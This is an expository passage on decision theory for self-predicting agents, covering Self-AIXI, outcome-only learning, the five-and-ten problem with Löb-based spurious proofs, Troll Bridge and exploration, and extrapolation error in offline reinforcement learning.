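Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one mixture over environments, which it updates on percepts, and another over policies, which it updates on its own actions. At each step the agent optimises only its next action, choosing the one with the highest expected reward, assuming it will afterwards behave as its policy mixture predicts. As it learns to predict its own improved choices, its reward estimates begin to reflect them, and under certain assumptions its behaviour converges to AIXI's.

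One assumption is that the policy class contains Self-AIXI itself. Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class, but reflective oracles supply one. Another assumption concerns untaken actions, and Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that it amounts to assuming the conclusion.

His counterexample is an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It can swim well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose the reward per step is 0.5 for staying, 1 on the other island and 0 after drowning. Jumping takes one step, which gives no reward, and each step counts for 0.99 of the one before. If the agent thinks it would swim with probability 40%, it values jumping at about 0.4 and stays. It never enters the water, so its estimate never changes. An agent that planned two steps ahead would plan to swim and so value jumping at 0.99.

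Self-AIXI stays on the island because of a belief about its own future action, not about the sea. AIXI cannot have this problem, because it assumes that it will carry out its plans.

Meulemans and colleagues state a version of the assumption that they call sensibly off-policy. Let $G(ha)$ be the amount by which the best possible value after action $a$ is expected to exceed the value of behaving as the agent predicts it will. From some time on, the condition requires

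$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\max_a G(ha)\Big]\ \le\ (1+\alpha)\,\mathbf{E}\big[G(ha_t)\big],\qquad 0<\alpha<\frac1\gamma-1,$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, $\gamma$ is the discount, and the average is over histories that the agent expects from its own policy. With $\gamma=0.99$, the gap after any other action can be at most about 1% larger than the gap after the action taken. The island breaks this rule. After jumping, the gap is $1-0.4=0.6$. After staying, it is $0.99-0.5=0.49$, and 1% more than that is only 0.495.

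Meulemans and colleagues say that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy the condition, and they avoid it by letting the agent plan further ahead as time goes on, which would get it off the island. But such an agent also assumes that it will control more of its later actions, which can be false. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

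Wyeth therefore prefers one-step planning for his own design, which does Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle on the joint sequence and treats the action it is considering as evidence. This agent learns about untaken actions only if something, such as faulty hardware, gives every action at least a fixed chance of happening at every step. Its estimates for all actions then converge to the true ones. Wyeth acknowledges that he has in effect added an exploration rate.

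Wyeth also tried to prove that self-trust is enough without such faults. If the world is deterministic and the agent puts nearly all its weight on the true hypothesis about itself and that world, its policy should be nearly optimal. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. For example, if the agent is 99% sure that it is the kind of agent that stays on the island, that hypothesis gives jumping probability zero. Conditioning on a jump eliminates the hypothesis, so the remaining 1% of the weight determines everything the agent expects from jumping. The more certain the agent is about itself, the more its beliefs about other actions depend on hypotheses it considers nearly impossible.

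Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures stay within a constant factor of each other on every history. This is enough for both to converge on what happens, but their predictions about a deviation can still differ permanently, since probabilities of 0.26 and 0.5 are within a constant factor of each other.

### Learning from outcomes only

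Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, also starts from a universal mixture over whole histories but forbids the agent to learn from its own actions. After actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$ and outcomes $o_1,\dots,o_t$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ is proportional to

$$w_\nu\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(o_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The product does not include the probabilities of the actions. In the two-hypothesis example, this agent expects a good outcome with probability 0.5 after either action.

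Ortega's agent doesn't update on its own actions, because doing so would create a feedback loop. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' weights and takes an action which that hypothesis predicts, rather than maximising reward. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses agree about every outcome, but one gives action 1 a 90% probability and the other gives it 10%. If the agent updated on its own actions and happened to choose action 1 three times, the odds would become 729 to 1 for the first hypothesis, and the agent would go on choosing action 1 most of the time. It would be nearly certain of the first hypothesis without having learned anything about the world. Under Ortega's rule the odds stay even.

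Wyeth and Hutter mention in passing a mixture of the same kind, which turns every joint hypothesis into an environment and then updates those environments on percepts alone. They show that it dominates both joint AIXI's mixture and AIXI's own, so in the copying environment its total error on the rewards is bounded, whatever the actions are.

In Ortega's account, the agent learns how to act from other people's behaviour. The actions it sees others take are outcomes from its point of view, so they count as evidence. If it sees a list of films with their labels and the last label is missing, it can fill the gap by predicting what would have come next. This can go wrong because the agent can tell beforehand which labels it will have to supply. The hypothesis "correct labels when shown, reversed labels when asked" then fits every label it has seen. Its own answers aren't evidence, so nothing would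 ever count against that hypothesis.

Ortega's remedy is to toss a coin at each gap to decide whether the world or the agent fills it. The agent predicts before it learns the result, and the toss doesn't depend on the right answer. Let $\Delta$ be the agent's expected error at a gap before the toss, and let $\rho$ be the probability that the agent has to fill it. On average, the gap adds $\rho\Delta$ to the total error where the agent acts and $(1-\rho)\Delta$ to the total where it only watches. With $\rho=0.75$, the first total is three times the second. Solomonoff's bound limits the second total. If the program for the world takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693 in logarithmic loss, so the total where the agent acts is at most about 2,080.

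This guarantee covers what the world would have written in the gaps that the agent filled, even though the agent never observes it. It holds because the coin could have let the world fill each gap. It does not cover an action that neither the agent nor anyone it watches ever takes. The prior determines the agent's predictions about such an action, as it does for AIXI.

### Should a choice count as evidence?

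The joint agent's figures of 0.26 and 0.74 are not mistakes in themselves. If one of the two hypotheses produced both the actions and the outcomes, then among many such cases, 26% of those with action 1 would end well, and an outside observer should predict 26%. Meulemans and colleagues show that, averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, a joint predictor's logarithmic loss is never higher than that of a predictor that splits the same prior into independent parts.

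But that average assumes that each world also produces the actions in it. An agent that takes action 0 because a calculation assigned that action 0.74 is no longer choosing in the way that either hypothesis describes. Its choice is therefore no evidence about which hypothesis is true, and an agent that gives up a bonus of 0.1 to obtain good news just loses 0.1. This objection seems strong in the two-hypothesis example.

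The objection to treating one's own choice as evidence has less force when the agent's reasoning itself connects its action to the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Causal reasoning recommends defecting, because that gives 1 more whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same calculation and reaches the same result, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. An agent that counts its choice as evidence of the copy's choice cooperates and gets 2.

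Meulemans and colleagues also let the agent learn whether it faces a copy of itself. The agent gives probability $\alpha$ to playing a copy and $1-\alpha$ to playing an independent opponent, and it cares only about the current round. With these payoffs, it cooperates once the probability of a copy exceeds one half. At $\alpha=0.1$, two such agents start by defecting. Each time they make the same move, the copy hypothesis becomes more probable, because it requires only one policy to produce the observed moves, while the alternative requires two. If a policy drawn from the prior has a ½ chance of defecting in the first round, a ¼ chance of defecting in the first two, and so on, both agents cooperate from the fifth round.

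A Cartesian agent can also come to cooperate, but for a different reason. If its hypotheses include an environment in which the opponent's move always copies its own, that hypothesis gains weight in the same way, and the agent cooperates because it thinks its move causes the opponent's. It predicts the actual history as well as the joint agent does. Meulemans and colleagues object that the agent's belief about causation is false, since neither player's move affects the other's in the same round. They add that a high prior for such an environment is harder to justify than a high prior for having a copy.

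In either case, the agent cooperates because of what it believes about an action it has stopped taking. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the opponent is a stranger who always cooperates. The agent cooperates from the first round, and every round makes it more confident that it is playing a copy. It keeps cooperating for a payoff of 2 because it believes defecting would bring 1, when defecting would actually bring 3.

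## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that reasons about its own choice

An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about how much money it gets, so it should take the ten. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use this choice to show how an agent that can reason about its own program may take the five. It may do so because it has found a valid proof that taking the ten would bring it nothing.

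The agents in the last section learned from experience what they tend to do. An agent that has its own source code can sometimes work out its next action before taking it, and this changes what it means to ask about an action it won't take.

### What the other bill would have brought

For a Cartesian agent, the world is a function from actions to results. Choosing 5 yields 5, and choosing 10 yields 10. The agent's own program is not part of the function, so the function has a value for both actions, whichever one the agent picks. A chronological semimeasure has the same form.

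For an embedded agent, the world is a program that contains the agent's program. The world program runs the agent's program, which returns an action $A$, and pays the agent $U=A$ dollars. If the agent's program returns 5, anybody can prove $A=5$ by running it. An agent that asks "What if I took the ten?" is then asking what would follow if the provably false statement $A=10$ were true.

Ordinary logic gives an unhelpful answer, because "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. When $A=10$ is false, "if $A=10$ then $U=10$" is true, but so is "if $A=10$ then $U=0$". Vladimir Slepnev points out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) that, by the same logic, a different choice would have made Santa appear.

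People run into the same oddity. In an online discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski imagines someone who knows they will take the ten and tries to picture taking the five. They may conclude that they would have to be blind to do so. This absurd prediction is harmless because it concerns the option they should reject anyway. It does harm when an agent is about to take the five and makes the absurd prediction about the ten.

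### A valid proof that ten dollars are worth nothing

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev described an agent that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $x$, I get $y$" and takes the action with the highest $y$. *Embedded Agency* uses a simplified version, in which the agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the five brings one amount and taking the ten brings a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect the search to fail.

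It succeeds because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "P is provable" in some formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\ \to\ \Box P.$$

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable in that system, then it can prove P. A system therefore can't certify in advance that whatever it proves is true, except for statements it can already prove. For example, taking P to be "0 = 1" shows that a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

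Now let P be the statement

$$(A=5\to U=5)\ \text{ and }\ (A=10\to U=0).$$

Suppose that P is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof of P, or of another statement that ranks the five above the ten, and the agent takes the five. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because its premise, that the agent takes the ten, is false. So if P is provable, it is true. This argument uses only the two programs, so the agent's formal system can carry it out and prove $\Box P\to P$. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

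Every step of this proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious, is valid. The system also proves, from the world program alone, that taking the ten brings 10. Together, the two statements about the ten imply only that the agent doesn't take it, which is true. The agent avoids the ten because of the spurious proof, and that proof's conclusion about the ten is true only because the agent avoids it.

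Unlike the agent at the one-way door, which lacked data about the far side, this agent knows both programs completely. More thinking doesn't help it either, because a longer search only makes it more likely to find the proof.

### The order of the search

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to look for one particular statement isn't trying to maximise its money. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by having the agent take the five if it finds the proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about what each action yields, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would take the ten, since the legitimate proof that the ten is better is very short.

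However, the fairer agent's choice depends on which proof it finds first. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how this can go wrong. UDT is updateless decision theory, which Slepnev was trying to formalise. Suppose the world program runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof has to follow that computation, which might take a million lines. A spurious proof can skip it by showing that the agent never reaches that part of the program. An agent that looks at the shortest proofs first may then find the spurious one first. If the long computation ended by paying 0 instead of 10, the 5 would be the right choice, but the agent might take it because of a spurious proof.

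The weakness comes from comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that takes any action it can prove will bring, say, at least 7 dollars. This agent is safe because it needs a proof only about the action it then takes, so the premise of the "if" statement is true and the agent does get at least 7 dollars. The problem returns for an agent that has the ten as a fallback and switches to the five only if it can prove that the five is better, because that proof also involves a claim about the ten, which the agent then doesn't take.

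### Acting against a proof about oneself

Vladimir Nesov suggested a remedy in 2011, and Slepnev built it into his agent. The agent begins by "playing chicken with the universe". If its formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action immediately. Otherwise it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

With this rule, the agent takes the ten. The system can prove from the world program alone that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. If it also proved that taking the ten yields 0, the contradiction would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only true statements therefore has no such spurious proof.

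To apply the rule, the agent has to know that no proof exists, and failing to find one doesn't establish that. Slepnev therefore gave it an oracle for the halting problem. A later reply under *Threatening to do the impossible* notes that a formulation in provability logic doesn't need the chicken rule, and that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length removes the need for an oracle.

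If the system is sound, the agent never has to carry out its threat, but because of the threat it can never prove what it will do.

### When the ten has almost no probability

An agent could also use probabilities in place of proofs. It would value the ten at the average payoff in the cases where it takes the ten:

$$\mathbf{E}[U\mid A=10]=\frac{\sum_u u\,P(U=u,\ A=10)}{P(A=10)}.$$

If the agent knows that it will take the five, then $P(A=10)=0$ and the formula divides zero by zero. The same thing happened when we asked what follows a symbol that a source never prints. A Bayesian agent that gives probability 1 to every logical truth and knows its own program and inputs can't avoid dividing zero by zero.

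A little uncertainty makes the ratio defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would fail in many other ways, so the agent expects going right to turn out terribly. An agent that always goes left for this reason is reasoning badly.

The same can happen with the two bills. Suppose the agent gives probability $10^{-9}$ to taking the ten in normal working order. It gives probability $10^{-6}$ to a fault that makes it grab the ten and then drop it down a drain. Its estimate for the ten is

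$$\frac{10^{-9}\times10+10^{-6}\times0}{10^{-9}+10^{-6}}\approx0.01,$$

so it takes the five. If the two probabilities were the other way round, the estimate would be 9.99. The ten wins only if the agent considers the normal explanation more likely than the fault. An agent that expects to take the five has no reason to think so, and by taking the five it confirms its expectation.

Repeating the choice doesn't correct the mistake. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this for logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade, and sets them so that no trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between the two bills, taking the one with the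 higher conditional expectation. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money and bets heavily that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. These bets make the agent take the five every time, which voids them, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat them in the next round.

A commenter suggested requiring the market to give each action at least a small probability. The reply was that this would cost the trader nothing, because its bets settle only when the agent takes the ten.

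### The case for conditional probabilities alone

Perhaps the agents in these examples have unreasonable beliefs, and conditional probabilities are enough. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, develops this view by splitting a decision-maker into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides. Even if the first part has inspected the second in every detail, the second may change slightly before it runs, and often nobody can predict a program's output without running it. A realistic agent should therefore give every option a positive probability, so that conditioning on an option never means dividing by zero.

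The five-and-ten problem is easy for an agent that gives each action positive probability and is certain of the payoffs. If $P(U=A)=1$, then $\mathbf{E}[U\mid A=10]$ is exactly 10, even if the agent thinks its chance of taking the ten is one in a trillion. According to a reply to Garrabrant's post, logical inductors similarly handle his version of the problem correctly if they respect the rules of propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever has been proved. The agent that feared a fault went wrong because it thought the fault would change the payoff. A defender could add that if that agent ever did take the ten, a fault really would be the most likely explanation.

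The view also needs no separate theory of what would have happened, and it can explain the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In this problem, a clear box contains \$1,000 and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Some people take only the opaque box, while others take both because the prediction is already made and the clear box adds \$1,000 either way.

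In Hoang's version, the predictor starts from the same prior as the agent and has all the agent's data and more. It calculates a probability $\omega$ that the agent will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability $\omega$. Let $p$ be the agent's own probability that it will take only the opaque box, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $\omega$ as the agent sees it. Conditional probabilities then favour taking only the opaque box exactly when

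$$\frac{r}{R}\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $r$ and $R$ are the two prizes. With the usual prizes and $p=0.5$, it is enough for $\sigma$ to be about 0.016. In other words, the predictor's estimate needs to differ from the agent's own by only a percentage point or two. If the predictor knows nothing extra, $\sigma$ is zero and the agent should take both boxes. The two camps may therefore disagree about whether anyone could know more about a person's choice than that person does.

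The solution to the five-and-ten problem depends on how certain the agent is about the payoffs. If the agent gives probability $\delta$ to the payoff rule failing, the probability that the rule fails given that the agent takes the ten can be as high as $\delta/P(A=10)$. If $\delta$ is one in a million and the agent has a 1% chance of taking the ten, that probability is at most one in 10,000. If the chance of taking the ten is one in a billion, the probability can be anything up to 1, depending on how the agent explains having taken the ten.

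### Boxes that react to what the agent expects

Hoang also proves a limit on his own approach. An agent must choose one of $n$ opaque boxes. The agent is certain that a predictor has the same data and prior, and can therefore calculate the probability the agent gives to choosing each box. The predictor puts the only reward in the lowest-numbered box to which the agent gives a probability of at most $1/n$. Such a box always exists because the probabilities add up to 1.

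The agent can work out which box has the reward, but by construction it gives itself at most a $1/n$ chance of choosing that box. So it assigns probability at least $1-1/n$ to making a choice it considers bad, which is at least 90% with ten boxes. If the agent reliably picked the right box, it would assign that choice a high probability, and the reward would be in a different box. If the agent is only nearly certain about the predictor, the lower bound on the probability of a bad choice is slightly smaller.

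Garrabrant describes a game of matching pennies with a similar structure. The agent wins if both players show the same side. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its pick, and always shows the side the agent is less likely to choose. An agent that shows heads 90% of the time wins 10% of its games, and each time it loses, tails would have won. If it switches to showing mostly tails, heads becomes the better choice. It does best by tossing a fair coin, which wins half the time.

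AIXI escapes Hoang's theorem because its framework rules out such predictors. In AIXI's environments, the reward may depend on the action but not on how likely the agent thought the action was. Formally, for any two probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathbf{E}[R\mid X,\ P(X)=p]=\mathbf{E}[R\mid X,\ P(X)=q],$$

where $X$ is the chosen action and $R$ the reward. Hoang considers this restriction unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, where something else may analyse it.

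Replacing conditional probabilities with causal reasoning wouldn't help with the boxes. The agent knows where the reward is, and choosing a box doesn't move it, so the agent would choose the same box with either method.

### Taking an action to find out what it does

Garrabrant's remedy for the repeated five-and-ten problem is exploration. In a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, the agent takes the ten regardless of what it expects to get. These rounds settle the bets on what the ten brings, and a trader who keeps betting that it brings nothing loses money each time. The agent learns to take the ten in all but at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds.

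When an agent explores an outside world, it gets evidence about facts that exist whether or not it explores. When it reasons about its own choice, exploration also gives meaning to the question of what taking the ten would have yielded, which becomes the question of what the ten did yield when the agent took it while exploring. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it might then treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. One way to ensure this is a rule that whenever the agent is too sure of its action, it takes a different one.

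This definition gives the wrong answer when the world responds to the reasons for an action or to how predictable it was. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores in this way applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants somebody who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may not think a one-off worth punishing. The agent therefore learns that stealing is profitable, but an agent that steals routinely doesn't get the job.

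Garrabrant gives an example with a predictor that has the same beliefs as the agent. For illustration, suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus 100 dollars times the predictor's probability that it takes the five. If the agent takes the five 99% of the time, it gets $5+99=104$ dollars in an ordinary round and $10+99=109$ when it explores by taking the ten, because the predictor can't tell which rounds are exploratory. The agent learns that the ten is better and begins to take it 99% of the time. The predictor's probability of the five then drops to 1%, and the usual payoff falls to $10+1=11$ dollars.

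Someone who reasons causally would accept this result, because the prediction in each round is fixed and taking the ten adds 5 dollars. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant says that giving an agent a private source of randomness makes it reason causally. Another participant had proposed an exploration probability smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent never actually explores but the conditional probabilities still exist. Garrabrant replied that conditioning on such an event is like reaching in from outside and changing the agent's action.

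### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. He credits the results about this problem to Sam Eisenstat. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* states a problem of this type as two short programs. The agent gets 5 for staying off the bridge. For crossing, it gets 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing gives 10, and otherwise stays.

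Arithmetic proves that crossing pays 0, even though nearly everyone believes that arithmetic is consistent, in which case crossing should pay 10. Suppose this statement is provable and the agent crosses. The agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10. The two payoffs contradict each other, so arithmetic also proves that the agent doesn't cross. But arithmetic can also prove that the agent does cross, by following the program as it runs. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, so the bridge blows up and crossing pays 0. So if the statement is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement itself.

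The agent stays and gets 5. Demski thinks this is understandable for an agent that acts only on proof, because it can't prove that its own logic is sound. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, as though the agent could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across.

A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, arguing that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski answered with a chess analogy. A player who assumes that only a madman would make a certain move will expect to play badly after it, and so will never make it. The move then looks mad only because the player's own assumption rules it out.

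An agent that can weigh risks does no better. Suppose crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0 and the explosion is worth −10. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is the chicken rule again. If it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the expectations are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

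Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10, and suppose that the agent crosses. Crossing can't have looked better to the agent, which was certain of −10, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent is certain from the start that crossing brings −10, so it stays. It would give up the chance of 10 even if the explosion brought a loss of only a millionth of a unit.

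This example counts heavily against the view that conditional probabilities are enough. Both actions have positive probability, so every conditional probability is defined, but the agent still refuses a bet that almost anyone would take.

Exploration doesn't help, because it is close to the chicken rule. One can turn the chicken rule, "do whatever you have proved you won't do", into "do whatever has probability 0", then "do whatever has probability below $\varepsilon$", and finally the exploration rule, "do everything with probability $\varepsilon$". In the version of the problem for exploring agents, the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as exploration, and nearly the same proof works. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

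An agent that learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs has a milder problem. *musings on exploration* uses payoffs of 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing and 0 if the bridge blows up, which happens exactly when the agent crosses to explore. An agent that usually stays will see only exploratory crossings, so it values crossing at 0 and keeps staying. An agent that starts out crossing may keep crossing forever, since its average payoff from crossing is 0.99 if 1% of its crossings are exploratory. Demski doesn't count this as a case of Troll Bridge because the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The logical agents become certain whatever they believed before.

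Demski also says that such situations aren't high on his list of practical worries and that the problem may be too hard. But agents of this kind can't cross the bridge if they use the chicken rule, and without it they are open to spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls.

### Specifying what would have happened

The remaining option is to specify the outcome of each action independently of the agent's probabilities. Causal decision theory does this by treating the action as an intervention in a graph of causes and effects. This gives a value of 5 for taking one bill and 10 for taking the other, however unlikely the agent was to take either. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein try to extend this reasoning to logically impossible suppositions. One attempt uses graphs and the other a search for proofs.

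*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes a version for agents that search for proofs. The agent numbers its decisions. To evaluate taking the ten dollars, it considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it takes the ten immediately at this decision. Because the copy does take the ten, the statement about what it gets has a true premise, and the spurious proof no longer works.

A reply in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* says that solutions like this bring back the Cartesian barrier, because they separate the agent's decision from everything else. This does no harm in the five-and-ten problem, since the agent's choice affects the world in only one place. In other problems, someone has to decide which parts of the world count as the agent.

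Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem is an example. The world program runs the agent's program twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. If the modified copy replaces the agent only at the payout, the box's contents don't change, and taking both boxes gains an extra \$1,000. If it replaces the agent in both places, taking only the opaque box brings \$1,000,000 and taking both brings \$1,000. The world program has no labels marking where the agent's program runs, so the agent has to find those places itself. Slepnev's readers had already discussed such substitutions in 2011, and one of them pointed out that anyone who could find every instance of the agent in the world would already have solved the problem.

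## Offline reinforcement learning: valuing actions missing from the data

The agents in earlier sections could test a belief about an action by taking it. In offline reinforcement learning, a program has to produce a policy using only a fixed log of what somebody else did and what followed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials and online education among the possible uses, since nobody has accurate simulators of patients or students, and experimenting on real ones can harm them.

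Suppose a hospital has years of records on a drug that comes in eight doses. Each record gives the patient's state, the dose, a reward for how well the patient did, and the patient's next state. The doctors always gave the same dose to patients in the same state, so a program learning from the records has to guess what the other seven doses would have done.

### Values learned from other values

Many offline methods learn a Q-value for each state and action. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward a program can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, with each step's reward counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Q-values are discounted sums rather than the weighted averages used for AIXI, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step gives a Q-value of 100.

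The log may not contain a single patient whom the doctors treated in the best way from start to finish. The program therefore works with single steps. For each record of a state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Bootstrapping means using the current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. It lets the program combine parts of different patients' records. If one patient had a good first week, and another started the second week in the state the first had reached and also did well, the program can learn to give the first patient's treatment followed by the second's, even if no doctor ever did.

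But the maximum covers all eight doses, including the seven that the doctors never gave in state $s'$. A neural network estimates Q-values for those too, and the log has no outcomes to check them against. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

### How a value of 0 becomes 134

Suppose the drug does nothing and every reward is 0, so every correct Q-value is also 0. Suppose also that in each state the network values each of the seven unlogged doses at the logged dose's value plus a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The update picks the maximum, and the largest of seven such errors averages about 1.35.

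After one round of updates, the logged dose has a value of $0.99\times1.35$, or about 1.34. The next round adds another 1.35 before discounting, which gives 2.66. The value stops growing when

$$Q=0.99\,(Q+1.352),\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q=\frac{0.99\times1.352}{0.01}\approx134.$$

Even a drug that gave a reward of 1 at every step would be worth only 100.

More records of the same doses don't help to value the missing ones. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard algorithm on an expert's data from a simulated running robot. The learned values were large and positive, but the actual returns were negative, and adding data did not eliminate the difference.

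One live trial would correct the error for the dose it tests. The program would give a patient the dose with the highest Q-value, which is usually the one with the largest error. The result would enter the log, and later updates would fit the dose's value to it. The program would then try another overrated dose and correct its value too. Once no new errors entered, each round of updates would shrink the accumulated error of 134 by 1%, bringing it below 1 after about 490 rounds. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such errors may be useful for a program that can act, because they encourage exploration. But a program that always picks the highest value corrects only overestimates. It has no reason to try a good dose that it underrates, just as AIXI has no reason to open the door.

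### Where the guesses come from

AIXI's belief about the far side of the door comes from its prior over programs. In Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state and action, the closest equivalent is each entry's starting value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this kind of Q-learning, trained on a fixed log, converges to the optimal values of an altered world, in which any action missing from the log ends the episode with a reward equal to its entry's starting value. In the room with the one-way door, staying is worth 50 at a discount of 0.99. If the log shows only staying, the agent stays when the door's entry starts at 0 and leaves when it starts at 60. More records of staying would not change the door's entry.

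A neural network has no separate entry for each action. The same weights determine many Q-values, so fitting the logged actions also sets the values of untried ones. Fujimoto and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a world with two states and two buttons, A and B. Pressing B in the first state gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The log contains only the best behaviour, with one record of B in the first state and one of A in the second. They use an older method that estimates an action's value from records of the same action in similar states. It values B at about 50.3 and A at about 49.7 in both states, so it also presses B in the second state, where B gives no reward. The mistake comes from assuming that a button has the same value in every state, not from random error or a preference for short programs.

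A network's design could also count as a kind of prior, since it favours some guesses over others, but its values behave differently from those of a Bayesian mixture. A mixture averages over possible worlds, so it never gives an action a higher value than the action has in the best of those worlds. The drug's value cannot be 134 in any world where rewards stop at 1. The odds between two hypotheses that agree on all the data also stay fixed, whereas a network's value for an untried dose can change during training without any new evidence. AIXI's estimates for its own policy become accurate whatever it believes about the door, but bootstrapping spreads errors in the values of unlogged doses to the value of the logged one.

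### Two learners, one stream of data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested an algorithm called DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. One agent acted, and a second learned from its records without acting. They tried three logs of a million steps each, with five random seeds:

- everything an agent experienced while training with a lot of random noise added to its actions
- a growing log from which both agents learned at the same time
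- the behaviour of an agent that had finished training.

In all three cases, the offline learner did worse than the agent that collected the data. With the shared log, both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, but the offline one did much worse in every trial. With the trained agent's log, the offline learner overestimated the values of actions that the trained agent never took, so it soon drifted towards them, and it failed to learn.

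*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports scores that show the same failure, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. With expert data for the Hopper task, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm scored 0.7, while copying the expert scored 109.

The failure depends on the task and the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on 5,000 steps of entirely random behaviour in two toy tasks, and it learned well because the random actions had covered nearly everything relevant to the tasks.

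*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) is modelled on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled the movement. Only that one developed adequate eyesight. Ostrovski and colleagues paired two networks on 57 Atari games. Both received the same batches of data in the same order over 200 million steps of play, but only one, the active network, chose the moves.

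The passive network generally failed to match the active one. After 100 million steps, the two gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

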